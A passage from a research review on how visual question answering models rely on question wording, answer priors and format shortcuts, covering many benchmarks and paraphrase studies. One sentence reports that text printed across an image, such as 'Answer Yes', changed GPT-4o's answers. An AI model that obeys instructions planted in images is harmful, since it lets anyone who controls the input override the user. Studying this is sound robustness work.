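These tests do not isolate the effect of wording, because a withheld template also has a new program. Still, a model that understood the towel question but reasoned poorly should have scored about 50%. The link between the question's opening and the kind of answer better explains the score of 0%.

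### Template questions in training, human questions in the test

A more drastic test withholds all human wording from training. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues did this in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) with CLEVR, a dataset whose questions about simple shapes all come from templates. Crowd workers looked at CLEVR questions and then wrote new ones about CLEVR images that would be hard for a "smart robot". The answers had to be ones that already occurred in CLEVR. Three workers then answered each question, and the researchers removed any question that most of the three got wrong. The resulting dataset, CLEVR-Humans, has 17,817 training questions and 7,145 test questions.

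Johnson and colleagues trained four models on CLEVR and tested them on the human questions before and after fine-tuning on human questions. Their own model translates each question into a program and runs it on the image. The table also includes two later models, FiLM and MAC, with scores from a comparison in *VQA with no questions-answers training* (2018).

| Model | Template questions | Human questions, before fine-tuning | Human questions, after fine-tuning |
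|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (LSTM) | 47.0% | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| CNN+LSTM | 54.3% | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| CNN+LSTM with attention | 73.2% | 50.4% | 57.6% |
| Johnson and colleagues' model | 95.4% | 54.0% | 66.6% |
| FiLM | 97.6% | 56.6% | 75.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 57.4% | 81.5% |

The three best models each lost about 41 points. Fine-tuning on fewer than 18,000 human questions recovered 30% to 58% of that loss. Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned only the part of their model that turns questions into programs, and *FiLM* (2017) describes a similar procedure. These two models gained 12.6 and 19.3 points with no change to the part that processes the image, so the gains must come from handling the questions differently.

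The question-only model gained 9 points without access to the images, so some of the improvement may come from learning which answers are common among the human questions rather than from their wording.

The human questions also differ in content. Johnson and colleagues note that some are rewordings of CLEVR questions, while others use words like "left" in a different sense or require new skills. In *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), which introduced the MAC model, many of MAC's errors on human questions involved skills missing from its training, such as judging stability or reflections.

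*VQA with no questions-answers training* illustrates the difference with two examples. A version of Johnson and colleagues' model answered "What color is the item to the far left?" incorrectly with "blue" before fine-tuning and correctly with "purple" afterwards. The fine-tuned version answered "How many of these things could be stacked on top of each other?" with "2", but the correct answer was "8". The first question is similar to those generated from CLEVR's templates, while the second requires knowledge of how objects balance.

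Later results also suggest that both wording and difficulty matter. *Generalizing Visual Question Answering from Synthetic to Human-Written Questions* (2024) reports that MDETR scored 59.9% after training on templates and 81.7% after fine-tuning on human questions. A method that adds a large language model and answers through a chain of simpler questions reached 74.3% without training on human-written questions. The language model may have helped with the reasoning as well as the wording. GPT-4 with vision scored only 60.1%, which suggests that unfamiliar wording was not the only problem.

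COVR offers a cleaner comparison, because crowd workers had to reword its test questions without changing their meaning. VisualBERT, trained on program-generated questions, scored 67.6% on the originals and 57.9% on the rewordings. People scored 91.9% on a sample of the rewordings, so most were answerable. But at least one published rewording changes the question from how many images show mushrooms on a pizza on a table to how many mushrooms are on the pizza. Some of the 9.7-point drop may come from such errors.

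### Transfer between GQA and VQA

An earlier experiment by Hudson and Manning also used MAC, which they trained on either GQA or VQA and tested on the other.

| Tested on | Trained on the other dataset | After fine-tuning on the test's dataset | Trained on the test's dataset from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 52.1% | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| GQA | 39.8% | 46.5% | 54.1% |

The same-test drops are 16.2 points on VQA and 14.3 points on GQA, about twice as large as MAC's 6.8-point drop on the structure split. Larger drops are plausible because changing the dataset affects much more than wording. For example, GQA's vocabulary covers only 70.6% of VQA's answers, so missing answers alone could account for the drop on VQA.

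Fine-tuning regained only about half of each drop. One might expect a faster recovery if wording were the only problem, but the fine-tuning may have been brief or used few questions. Hudson and Manning instead took the same numbers as a sign that GQA's program-written questions are realistic and diverse, because a model trained on GQA did about as well on VQA as a simple CNN+LSTM model trained on VQA itself (51.6%).

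### A test for a single answer

All these tests average over many answers, but the conjecture about "dog" concerns only the formats that a model has seen with that one answer. Researchers could test it directly by withholding one of those formats for that answer and leaving the rest of the dataset unchanged.

They would first list the formats of open-ended questions with the answer "dog". For a photograph of a dog with a Frisbee, these might be:

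| Format | Example | What the question gives away |
|---|---|---|
| "What animal ...?" | "What animal is holding the Frisbee?" | The answer is an animal |
| "What is ...?" | "What is holding the Frisbee?" | Little |
| "Who is ...?" | "Who is holding the Frisbee?" | Suggests a person |
| Choice | "Is a dog or a cat holding the Frisbee?" | The answer is one of two |

"Which animal ...?" and "What kind of animal ...?" belong with the first format. If either stayed in the training data, the model would still have been trained to answer "dog" to a nearly identical question.

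Next, the researchers would take, say, 2,000 training photographs of dogs and write both a "What animal ...?" and a "Who is ...?" question for each. One training set, or *arm*, gets only the "Who is ...?" questions and the other gets only the "What animal ...?" questions, so both have the same photographs and the same number of "dog" answers. The rest of the dataset, including any other questions about dogs, must be identical in both arms. A third arm, with 1,000 questions in each format, serves as a control.

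All the models then answer both questions about a separate set of dog photographs. This applies the two-by-two comparison to a single answer, so the relevant difference is between models on the same question. The table uses invented accuracies to show what different outcomes would mean. "Withheld" is the accuracy of the model that never saw the format with "dog", and "kept" is the accuracy of the model that did.

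| "What animal ...?" withheld / kept | "Who is ...?" withheld / kept | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 65% / 65% | "Who is ...?" is harder, but the model does not depend on format |
| 55% / 80% | 40% / 65% | The model depends on format in both directions |
| 80% / 80% | 40% / 65% | The model can use the word "animal" without practice on dogs, but has to learn that "who" can refer to a dog |
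| 55% / 80% | 65% / 65% | The model has probably learned that "What animal ...?" is answered with other animals |
| 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | The model can hardly recognise the dogs, so the test is uninformative |

The third outcome would fit the failures that Agrawal and colleagues found for "dog" and "cat", but it would support only a narrow version of their conjecture, while the second outcome would support a more general one.

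Answer priors make the result harder to interpret. If "What animal ...?" stays in the training data for cats and horses but not for dogs, the model can learn that "dog" is never the answer to such questions. A second version of the experiment could withhold the format for all animals. If accuracy on dogs no longer drops, the answer prior was probably responsible, and if it still drops, the unfamiliar wording is the better explanation. Wrong answers of "cat" would suggest that the model relied on its prior for "What animal ...?", and wrong answers of "man" would suggest that it relied on its prior for "who".

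The model's pretraining also matters. A model like LXMERT, which learned from VQA questions during pretraining, may already have seen the withheld format with the answer "dog". Finally, small differences could be chance. With 1,000 test photographs and accuracies near 60%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. A gap of less than about 4 points would therefore be weak evidence.

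### The closest published tests

No published study appears to have withheld the question formats of a single answer in this way. The closest is *Separating Skills and Concepts for Novel Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Wu and colleagues, 2021). It removed the answers to VQAv2 training questions that combined a particular skill with a particular kind of object, such as counting animals, and then tested models on that combination. The models could still learn to count other things and to answer other questions about animals. The baseline scored 62.8% on average over seven such tests, and a training method that separates skills from objects raised this to 64.3%. The same procedure would work for question formats, but this study withheld tasks, such as counting animals, rather than different wordings of the same question.

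Other studies withhold words or templates from training for all answers at once. In *Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering* (2016), every test item contains a word that is missing from training. *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA* (2021) divides question templates between training and test. *Investigating the Scaling Effect of Instruction Templates for Training Multimodal Language Model* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 25 handwritten templates that were not in the training data, but these change only the instructions around a question.

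*When to Trust the Answer* (2025) comes closer to changing only the wording. It rewords all 35 template questions in EndoVis18-VQA, a surgical dataset, and keeps every image, answer and data split the same. However, many of the reworded questions are more explicit than the originals, so they may be easier to understand as well as less familiar.

Two recent studies found that improvements from fine-tuning can persist when questions are reworded. In *OpenView* (2025), fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose VLM, from 49.5% to 61.6% on questions about what lies outside the picture. After a language model reworded every test question, the fine-tuned model still scored higher than GPT-5, which had 59.6%. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), a fine-tuned VLM scored 87.3% on rewritten questions about spatial relations, compared with 62.0% for the same model without fine-tuning.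 If the fine-tuned models had depended strongly on the original wording, they would have lost much of these gains. But both results are averages, which could hide a large loss on a single answer.

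## How a question format becomes a shortcut

Withholding a question format from training can show that a model depends on the format, but not what the model learned from it. The format may predict one particular answer or a type of answer, or it may contain a category word that narrows the possible answers. Each cue should lead to a different kind of mistake when the format changes, so wrong answers can help identify the cue.

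### Three cues in a question format

| What the format predicts | Example | Expected mistake | Closest published case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | "What ... sitting on?" usually has the answer "chair" | Answering "chair" when someone is sitting on a wall, or missing a chair when the question has another format | "helmet" |
| A type of answer | "Who is ...?" usually asks for a person | Giving a kind of answer that doesn't fit the question | "woman" |
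| Membership of a category | "What animal ...?" leaves only animals | Missing a dog when the question doesn't mention animals | The drop on "dog" |

ViLBERT, fine-tuned on VG, answered "helmet" when asked "What protective gear is he wearing?" about a skateboarder who wore no helmet. The usual cue for that answer was present. Agrawal and colleagues (2022) classify this error under answer priors rather than question format, and words like "protective" may have mattered more than the question's structure.

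Their rankings of answer classes suggest that the problem goes beyond helmets. For VG-to-VQAv2, "0" is among the five answers with the largest weighted drops for all five models, and "nothing" is among them for four. VG's workers wrote questions about things they could see, so the answer to a VG question about what someone is wearing is probably almost always a garment or a piece of equipment. A model fine-tuned on such questions gets little practice in answering "nothing".

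The same model answered "woman" to "Is the person who is cutting these carrots right handed or left handed?", a format that VG's rules exclude. The question contains the words "who is cutting these carrots", which would be a typical VG question on their own. "Woman" would be a sensible answer to that shorter question, so the model may have responded to those familiar words.

The missed "dog" answers are most consistent with the loss of a category word, because GQA's questions mention "animal" and VG's often don't. But "Who is holding the Frisbee?" also begins with "who", which usually signals that the answer is a person. "What is on the leash?" is a better example because it leaves out the category word without adding that second cue.

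A category word gives information about the answer, so using it is not in itself a shortcut. It becomes one if the model relies on the word so much that it never learns to pick out the dog from everything else in the picture.

### An example with invented counts

Bayes' rule shows how a format can make an answer likely before the model receives the image. Suppose a training set has 100,000 questions, with these invented counts:

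| Answer | "What ... sitting on?" | "What kind of furniture ...?" | Other formats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chair" | 600 | 20 | 380 | 1,000 |
| Anything else | 900 | 380 | 97,720 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 400 | 98,100 | 100,000 |

Only 1% of all questions have the answer "chair". For the format F = "What ... sitting on?", the probability is

P(chair | F) = P(F | chair) × P(chair) / P(F) = 0.6 × 0.01 / 0.015 = 0.4.

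The format alone raises the probability of "chair" from 1% to 40%. For "What kind of furniture ...?", it is only 20/400 = 5%.

A format makes an answer more likely only if it is more common with that answer than with others. If 60% of the chair questions were "What is this?", but so were 60% of all other questions, the format would leave the probability of "chair" at 1%. Researchers therefore also need to count how often the format occurs with other answers.

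Now add a photograph in which a chair is partly hidden. Suppose such a picture is nine times as likely when the answer is "chair" as when it is something else, whichever format the question has. Multiplying the odds by nine gives

- "What ... sitting on?": (0.40 / 0.60) × 9 = 6, or a probability of 86%.
- "What kind of furniture ...?": (0.05 / 0.95) × 9 ≈ 0.47, or a probability of 32%.

For the same picture, the model assigns a fairly high probability to "chair" in one question format but may give another answer in the other. If half of the furniture questions in its training set had the answer "chair", the second probability would be 90%. The model uses its training data well in both cases, but the data no longer match the test.

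The format matters much less when the picture is clear. If the visual evidence favours "chair" by 1,000 to 1, the two probabilities are 99.9% and 98%. A model could therefore depend on format and still do well on easy photographs, making most of its errors on objects that are small, dark or partly hidden.

Training rewards the use of this cue because it penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Consider only whether the answer is "chair", and ignore the image. On the 1,500 "sitting on" questions, a model that always gives "chair" a probability of 1% has an average penalty of

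−0.4 × ln 0.01 − 0.6 × ln 0.99 ≈ 1.85.

A model that uses the format and assigns a probability of 40% has an average penalty of −0.4 × ln 0.4 − 0.6 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.67. The cue can also slow down visual learning. In a standard model that chooses one answer from a list, a training example raises the correct answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Once format and weak visual evidence together bring p to 86% for a chair question, 1 − p is only 0.14, compared with 0.99 at the start, so there is less to gain from recognising chairs better.

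Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) made the same general point about the VQA models of their time in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*. They called the models' odd behavior "in some sense 'correct'" because the training objective is meant to capture the statistics of the dataset.

### Answers that depend on the first half of the question

To study these habits, the researchers gave three models trained on the original VQA dataset only the beginning of each question, then added more words and recorded when the answer changed. They also measured how far each test example was from the most similar training examples.

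| Model | Accuracy | Same answer after half the question | Share of full accuracy after half the question | Correlation of accuracy with distance from training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 54.1% | 40% | 68% | −0.41 |
| Attention model | 57.0% | 49% | 74% | −0.42 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 60.4% | 45% | 67% | −0.14 (not significant) |

For 40% to 49% of questions, the second half made no difference to the final answer. In one example, CNN+LSTM answered "2" after only "How many" and kept that answer through "How many different directions are the benches facing?" In another, the model answered "kite" after "What type of", switched to the correct answer, "grass", when the category word "surface" was added, and kept that answer through the rest of "What type of surface is the man standing on?"

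A model can settle on an answer before the end of the question without using a shortcut. If the picture shows one man on a lawn, a person could also answer after reading only "What type of surface". Cutting off the question shows which words affect the answer, but not whether the model learned to use them because one format dominated the training set.

The researchers also removed one part of speech at a time. Removing question words such as "what" and "how" changed the most answers overall. For questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers, removing nouns had the largest effect on CNN+LSTM and the attention model. This result does not isolate the effect of category words such as "animal" and "furniture", because the nouns also include words such as "leash" and "Frisbee".

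Relying on the question could help a model answer correctly. For 56% of the questions that occurred with at least 25 images, CNN+LSTM gave the same answer for at least half the images. On questions where it gave the same answer for 50% to 55% of the images, its average accuracy was 56%, slightly higher than on the whole validation set. The workers who wrote the questions could see the pictures, and they tended to ask "What covers the ground?" when the answer was snow.

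The distance results are correlations. For each test example, the researchers calculated the average distance from the model's combined representation of image and question to its nearest neighbours in the training set. From this distance alone, they could predict 67.5% of CNN+LSTM's mistakes, 66.7% of the attention model's and 55.1% of MCB's. They chose the number of neighbours that gave the strongest correlation for each model, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. Because the representation includes the image, an example may be distant because of an unusual picture rather than unusual wording. The same problem affects the correlations between question shifts and joint shifts in FRAMES-VQA.

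Accuracy correlated more strongly with how much the correct answer differed from the answers of the nearest training examples (−0.62, −0.62 and −0.47). CNN+LSTM failed on "What color are the safety cones?" when the cones were green, because the nearest training examples had almost the same question about orange cones. The "helmet" example also involved a familiar question with an unfamiliar answer.

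### Familiar wording with a rare answer

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built VQA-VS, a benchmark for this kind of failure. It has nine out-of-distribution test sets, each for a different cue or combination of cues. The earlier VQA-CP covered only question types and rearranged the training data to reverse their usual answers. Si and colleagues instead split VQAv2's labelled questions at random and built the out-of-distribution sets from rare cases in the ordinary test set.

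They began by labelling each question with its cues. The question type is one of 65 standard openings, such as "what color". The keyword is the word in the rest of the question that is most closely tied to the correct answer, according to the score

log [f(w, a) × K / (f(w) × f(a))],

where f(w, a) is the number of examples with both word w and answer a, f(w) and f(a) are the numbers with each, and K is the total. If "sitting" occurred only in the first format of the invented example, its score with "chair" would be log [600 × 100,000 / (1,500 × 1,000)] = log 40, since the word makes "chair" 40 times as likely. The key object is chosen in the same way from the objects in the image.

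Next, they grouped the test questions by cue and kept the groups in which some answers were much more common than others. They took only the questions with rare answers from these groups. A question about grass that isn't green could therefore be in the keyword test.

| Model | Ordinary test | Question type | Keyword | Two keywords | Question type and keyword | Key object in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
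| BUTD | 65.2% | 32.4% | 45.1% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 33.4% |
| BAN | 66.3% | 33.8% | 46.6% | 58.4% | 57.1% | 34.6% |
| LXMERT | 72.2% | 36.5% | 52.0% | 64.2% | 63.2% | 37.7% |

LXMERT, the only pretrained model of the three, was the most accurate on every test, but its accuracy fell about as much as the others' did, by 36 points on the question-type test and 20 points on the keyword test. These drops are consistent with models using both the opening of a question and individual words to predict the answer.

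Some of the drop would probably occur without any shortcut, because the tests also differ in difficulty. Most questions that begin "Is the" have the answer "yes" or "no", so the rare answers in this group come from questions like "Is the cat black or white?" Selecting rare answers therefore removes many yes/no questions, which are the easiest to guess. It also selects for answers of an unexpected type, so the question-type test may include failures like "woman" as well as "helmet".

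About 79% of the questions in the question-type test are also in the key-object test. For example, "who is" questions often come with pictures whose key object is a person, so a model that answers "man" could be using the word "who", the person in the picture, or both.

Results from a training method called LMH are some evidence that question types and keywords are separate cues. LMH gives less weight to training examples whose answer is easy to predict from the question type. It raised BUTD's score on the question-type test by 0.9 points but lowered it on the keyword test by 1.1 points.

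Si and colleagues also trained BUTD on different mixtures of common and rare answers while keeping the total number of examples the same. As the share of common answers grew, accuracy on the rare ones fell substantially for every cue. This is causal evidence that the training mix matters, but it doesn't prove that the shortcut alone is responsible, because the model also had fewer examples of rare answers to learn from.

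VQA-VS changes which answers go with a familiar cue, while the dog examples keep a familiar answer and change the wording of the question. A model could therefore do well on all nine VQA-VS tests and still fail to answer "dog" to "What is on the leash?"

### An internal feature linked to how a question is framed

PSF-Med changes the wording of a question while keeping the image and correct answer the same. Sadanandan and Behzadan used it to look inside a model for the cause of flips. The dataset has 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, with 92,856 paraphrases written by a language model. A second language model removed any paraphrase whose correct answer could differ from the original's.

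On the American X-rays, the share of paraphrases that changed the answer ranged from 3.3% for a fine-tuned version of MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for RadFM, another medical VLM. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed the answer in 6% to 8% of cases. Rewording the way a question asks about a finding changed it in 25% to 35%, even for edits as small as "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?" The structure of a yes/no question therefore seems to matter more than the medical vocabulary.

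To find out what changes inside MedGemma-4B, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. At layer 17 of 34, about 77 of 16,384 features were active for each word or word fragment. The researchers compared these features in 158 cases where a paraphrase had reversed the answer, and Feature 3818 stood out.

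They measured its effect on the *margin*, log p(yes) − log p(no), which is positive when the model favours "yes". In one case from their companion paper, the margin was 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?", while feature 3818 rose from 0 on the first question to 268 on the second. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the model's activity on the second question raised the margin to 2.0, which changed the answer back to "yes". This recovered (2.0 + 0.625) / (8.75 + 0.625) = 28% of the shift.

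Across all 158 cases, the change in the feature correlated with the change in the margin (0.71). Something else could have caused both changes, but the subtraction tests the feature directly. The subtraction recovered 45% of the shift on average and reversed 23 of the 158 flips, so feature 3818 has a causal effect on these answers but is not enough to explain most of the flips.

The researchers then set the feature to zero for all questions.

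| Change to MedGemma-4B | Flip rate | Accuracy | Same answer with a blank image | Answer changes with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% | 32.4% |
| A comparable feature set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% | 66.3% | 30.9% |

The flip rate fell by almost a third. The model's answers depended on the image at least as much as before, and perhaps slightly more, so it did not become more consistent by ignoring the image.

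It is less clear what the feature represents. PSF-Med describes it as a response to formal language, with activations of 302 to 386 for "Is there evidence of X?" and at most 50 for "Does this show X?" But in the companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan report 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and 0 for the formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?", and conclude that the feature distinguishes questions about the presence of a finding from questions about ruling it out. Neither description explains the pleural effusion case, in which both questions are about presence and neither is casual.

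The difference matters because a model needs to tell questions about presence from questions about exclusion. If the X-ray shows a collapsed lung, the answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" is "yes" and the answer to "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" is "no". A feature that tracks this distinction would be useful and would cause mistakes only when it responded differently to two questions with the same meaning.

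### Consistent answers without the image

A shortcut can also make a model more consistent. Every paraphrase of a question about pneumothorax still names the condition in some way. If a model bases its answer on how often that condition occurs in its training data, the answer will stay the same however the question is phrased. This may partly explain why MedGemma-27B had a low flip rate but usually gave the same answer without the X-ray. Giving it another patient's X-ray changed only 19.6% of its answers, compared with 30.8% for the 4-billion-parameter version.

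Removing the image can raise the flip rate, though. On questions about whether a finding is present, replacing the real X-rays with blank images raised MedGemma-4B's flip rate from 18.2% to 44.3% and MedGemma-27B's from 9.4% to 15.2%. This fits the chair example, in which wording has the most influence when the picture provides little evidence.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The question text must therefore contain strong cues to the answers, which the model learned through ordinary training. The experiment doesn't identify these cues, which could be question formats, medical terms or other patterns in the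 dataset.

A model that receives the image may use the same cues, and its answer alone won't show whether it did. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers with and without the image, then tests whether the model's internal activity shows which answers relied on the text.

### From these results to "dog"

Researchers have changed the length of questions, the mix of training answers, a model's internal features and the image, and each change affected the answers. None of the experiments changed the question formats that go with a single object. PSF-Med comes closest to testing wording alone, but its answer flips are between "yes" and "no", so they cannot show whether a model can no longer give an answer like "dog" when the word "animal" is missing.

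Testing a model with a blank image could show what it has learned from the question formats themselves. Researchers could give a model fine-tuned on GQA a blank grey image, ask "What animal is on the leash?", "What is on the leash?" and "Who is on the leash?", and record the probability it assigns to "dog" for each question. They would then compare these probabilities with how often "dog" is the answer to questions in each format in GQA, and repeat the test with a model fine-tuned on VG.

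If the probabilities followed the counts in both datasets, the models would have learned which formats predict "dog". If "What animal" raised the probabilities of all animals by about the same factor, the category word would be the more likely cue. Adding photographs in which the dog is more or less visible would then show how much visual evidence the models need to overcome an unfavourable format.

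## Whether general-purpose models still depend on wording

Agrawal and colleagues knew which questions their models had learned from, so they could check how questions about dogs are usually worded in GQA. This is rarely possible for a general-purpose VLM. Its training data are vast and often secret, and may include questions from VQAv2, GQA or VG. Without access to the data, nobody can tell whether "What is on the leash?" is new to the model or appeared thousands of times in training.

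In the two-by-two test, researchers choose both the fine-tuning format and the test wording, but with a ready-made VLM they control only the test wording. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the model is sensitive to wording. This doesn't show a failure to transfer from one format to another, because the paraphrase may not be the less familiar version.

Comparing accuracy before and after rewording gives a rough indication of whether a model is more familiar with a benchmark's original wording. If it is, it should do worse on paraphrases, as the older models in VQA-Rephrasings did by 9 to 12 points. If it is equally familiar with both versions, about as many answers should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, leaving accuracy about the same.

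Some developers release their training data, including the images and text used to train LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Researchers could search such data for formats that occur with a particular answer.

### Ten paraphrases per question

Rosenfeld and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-8B to write ten paraphrases of each question in NaturalBench, a benchmark that pairs every question with two photographs for which the correct answers differ. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. In one case, the model answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

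The model gave the same answer to every wording for 67% of the image–question pairs. For the other 33%, at least one of the ten paraphrases changed the answer, so as few as 3.3% of all the paraphrases may have changed it.

Accuracy was 85% on the stable pairs and 78.7% overall. On the unstable pairs, it must therefore have been about

(78.7 − 0.67 × 85) / 0.33 ≈ 66%.

A model that always gave the same answer to a question would score 50% on this benchmark, so the model was not simply guessing when its answer depended on the wording. Translating the questions into 11 languages had a similar effect. The answer stayed the same for 61% of pairs, and accuracy on those pairs was 87%.

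The model's confidence in an answer is a fairly poor predictor of whether it will give the same answer when the question is paraphrased. The correlation between confidence and stability under rewording was only 0.28, compared with 0.76 for stability under small changes to the image.

These results do not cover the closed models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention "harmless rephrasings" alongside these models in their abstract, but their results table for the two includes only changes to the image. For 93% of 560 images, at least one such change altered GPT-4o's answer, compared with 49% for Gemini. Most of the altered answers came from printing text such as "Answer 'Yes'" across the picture.

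### Eight ways to ask about a colour

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. A model can answer "blue" from the picture or "yellow" from general knowledge. The researchers asked about the colour in eight ways, from "What color is the banana?" to "Identify the color of the banana." They compared the scores the model gave to the two colour words as the first word of its answer, rather than collecting full answers.

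LLaVA-v1.5, LLaVA-Next and InternVL2, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, were each tested on 100 images. On average, all eight wordings favoured the same colour for 82% of the images. A single rewording agreed with the plain question 94% of the time. If the disagreements were spread at random, all seven rewordings would agree with the plain question for only 0.939⁷ ≈ 64% of the images. The disagreements must therefore be concentrated on certain images, where several wordings change the result.

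Larger models were not always more stable. Qwen2-VL-72B's answers to reworded questions agreed with its answers to the plain question 93% of the time, while InternVL2-26B's did so 80% of the time. Most of InternVL2-26B's disagreements came from two wordings, "Can you tell me the color of ...?" and "Describe the color of ...". With these, it favoured the colour in the picture for 55% to 57% of the images, compared with more than 76% for the other wordings.

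Some of this may come from the scoring. A natural reply to "Can you tell me ...?" can begin with "Yes", and a description can begin with "The", so the scores of "blue" and "yellow" as first words may not reliably indicate which colour the model would eventually name. The images are also unusual because what they show conflicts with general knowledge. Wording would probably matter less on ordinary photographs, where the two usually favour the same answer.

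Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used pictures that reverse the usual sizes of two objects, and changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?" Agreement was between 48% and 54%, close to chance. They suspect that the models match keywords instead of comparing the objects. The failure is serious, but the new question is not a paraphrase because its correct answer is different. The models switched to the other object about half the time, whereas a model that understood the new question would always switch and one that ignored the changed word never would.

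### Changed answers without lower accuracy

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how paraphrasing multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tumours affected models' answers and accuracy. They tested two general-purpose VLMs, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, as well as SlideChat, a specialised pathology model, and a text-only version of Qwen3. Paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of the answers, but they detected no change in accuracy for any of the four models.

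This is possible if the changes cancel out. Suppose rewording changes 20 answers out of 100. If 7 go from right to wrong, 7 from wrong to right and 6 from one wrong option to another, accuracy stays the same. The result is therefore no evidence that the models were more familiar with the benchmark's own wording. LXMERT showed the same pattern in CARETS, where neither version of a question was likely to be more familiar. But an answer that changes with the phrasing is a problem for a pathologist even if average accuracy does not fall.

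SlideChat needs separate treatment because it hardly used the slides. On 1,227 of the questions, it scored 74.8% with the slide and 74.4% without it. Qwen2.5-7B, the language model it is built on, scored 43.5% without the slide, so SlideChat's additional training must have taught it cues in the text that raised its score by about 31 points. If it relied on the same cues in the paraphrase test, the rewording did not remove them.

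The cues may be in the answer options, which paraphrasing the question would not normally change. Reordering the options lowered SlideChat's accuracy. Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" reduced it to below 40.7%, the accuracy of always choosing the most common letter.

The text around a question can also affect a model's answers. Even SlideChat, the most stable of the four models, changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the question varied. Adding a single line that assigned Qwen3-VL a persona changed its accuracy significantly.

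Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh (2026) also found little loss of accuracy in older models, even though these models had trained on questions from the same dataset. In *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage*, they tested LLaVA-13B and a smaller model, MM-CoT, on ScienceQA, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote five rewordings of each question, and the team checked them by hand. LLaVA kept its original answer for 87.5% of the rewordings and MM-CoT for 91.8%.

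LLaVA's accuracy was 90.3% on the rewordings and 91.5% on the original questions, with the latter averaged over every order of the answer options. The corresponding figures for MM-CoT were 91.4% and 91.0%. If fine-tuning on ScienceQA had made the models depend strongly on its wording, both should have done clearly worse on the rewordings. But the answer options stayed the same, and a model that can choose "dog" from a list might still fail to produce that answer on its own.

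### Searching for questions that fail

In all these tests, the researchers fixed the rewordings in advance and might have missed the ones that cause the most errors. In *FuzzingRL*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write questions that another, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gets wrong.

In each round, the question writer produced several questions about the same image and the same ability, such as counting. The target answered them, and GPT-4o or a human judge scored each question 1 if the answer was wrong, 0 if it was correct and −1 if the question had no answer in the image. The researchers trained the question writer to prefer the question with the highest score over the one with the lowest. After four rounds, the target's accuracy on newly generated questions fell from 86.6% to 65.5%.

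Most of this drop may be unrelated to wording. Paraphrase was one of eight question styles, and the published accuracies combine all eight. Other styles added negations, misleading context or imaginary changes to the scene. For example, asking how many cars there would be if 20 more arrived requires more reasoning than asking "How many cars are there here?"

Some of the errors do suggest sensitivity to wording. Xu and colleagues report that changing "Which one is closer to you?" to "Which one is closer to the camera?" could change the answer. They also found that models answered "yes" too often when a choice between two options became a yes/no question. They give no rates for either problem.

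Other models were later tested on one fixed set of generated questions. GPT-4o scored 83.9%, Gemini-1.5-Flash 78.7% and Qwen3-VL-32B 73.8%, while people answered every question correctly. There are no scores for the same models on ordinary questions, so these scores do not measure how much accuracy each model lost.

The 65.5% for the target also needs checking. In another comparison, Xu and colleagues report an error rate of 34.47%, the complement of 65.53%, but name GPT-4o as the model tested.

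The same method could test wording alone if the question writer were limited to paraphrases and people confirmed that each one kept the original meaning. This would find the wordings that a model handles worst, but it would not show how often ordinary users use them.

### Changing the response format

Turning an open-ended question into a yes/no question is a larger change than paraphrasing it, because the correct answer also changes. If the answer to "What is the person near the garbage bin wearing?" is "a coat", the answer to "Is the person near the garbage bin wearing a coat?" is "yes". The second question mentions the coat, so a model that answered the first correctly should easily answer the second.

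*Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models still depend on wording. The researchers first asked open-ended questions from the GQA benchmark and kept only those that a model answered correctly. They then used GPT-5.1 to rewrite each question as a yes/no question and as a multiple-choice question. They called a model inconsistent on a question if it got either new version wrong. The inconsistency rate was above 15% for Qwen2.5-VL, Google's Gemma 3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.1V. On the SeedBench benchmark, the rate reached 38% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and was highest for tasks such as counting and spatial relations.

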